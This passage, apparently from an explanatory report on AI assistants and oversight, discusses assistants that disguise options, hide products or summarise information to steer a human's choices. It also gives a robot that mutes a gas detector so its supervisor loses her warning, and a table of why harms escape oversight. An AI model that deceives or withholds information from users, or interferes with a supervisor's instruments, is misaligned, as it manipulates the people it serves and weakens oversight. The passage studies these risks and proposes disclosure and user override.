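An assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. In another example, she strongly prefers either computers built for graphics processors or those built for ordinary processors, but the assistant doesn't know which. When only computers for ordinary processors are available, the assistant can make one look as if it were built for graphics processors and watch what she picks. It can then make better choices for her later. It wouldn't need to do this if the two could communicate freely, or if she used her choices to signal her preference.

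Finally, less information can help someone who makes mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is better by either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary shows only which option is better, so a human who reads the summary expects a difference of 4. If she follows the usual choice formula with β = 1, she gets about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. With the manual, she picks the worse option more often when the difference is only 1, and she loses more from this than she gains from choosing more carefully when it is 7.

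In a simulation, a human chose among five products, and she and the assistant each knew different things about them. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding all but one product. When she chose more carefully, hiding too many did more harm than good because it kept her from using what she knew. The more private information the assistant had, the more hiding products helped.

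These results concern the best strategies in games with known rules and probabilities. They do not cover a well-meaning robot with mistaken beliefs about the world. If the robot wrongly believed that the gas detector gave false alarms, it might mute the detector to help the supervisor, and she would lose her only sign of the vapour. It would be safer to let the robot comment on the readings but not change them. Emmons and colleagues similarly suggest that AI systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

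### Which harms remain hidden?

The methods address different reasons for missing a harm:

| Why the harm goes unseen | What can reveal it | What the method needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsensed | Full inspections, random audits | An instrument that responds to the harm |
| Unrecognised | Expert inspections, reports from people affected | Somebody who understands or minds the harm |
| Delayed | Real or simulated hindsight, early indicators, pooled health records | A known link to the later outcome, or enough time to observe it |
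| Unrepresented | None of these on its own | An engineer who adds the missing feature |

None of the methods changes how the robot represents its surroundings. If solvent B gave off vapour only on carpet, the supervisor could discover the pattern through an audit, but a robot that doesn't represent floor type would have the same difficulty as the one that couldn't tell a rug from a bare floor.

Even a supervisor who used every method in the table would miss some harms. If every building used solvent B and the illness it caused was already common, health records would contain no unexposed group for comparison. A trial with another solvent could provide one, but somebody would first need a reason to run it. If the effect were too small for any feasible trial to detect, the supervisor could only make an assumption about the harm, such as assuming the worst, as some agents do about rewards they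 never observe.
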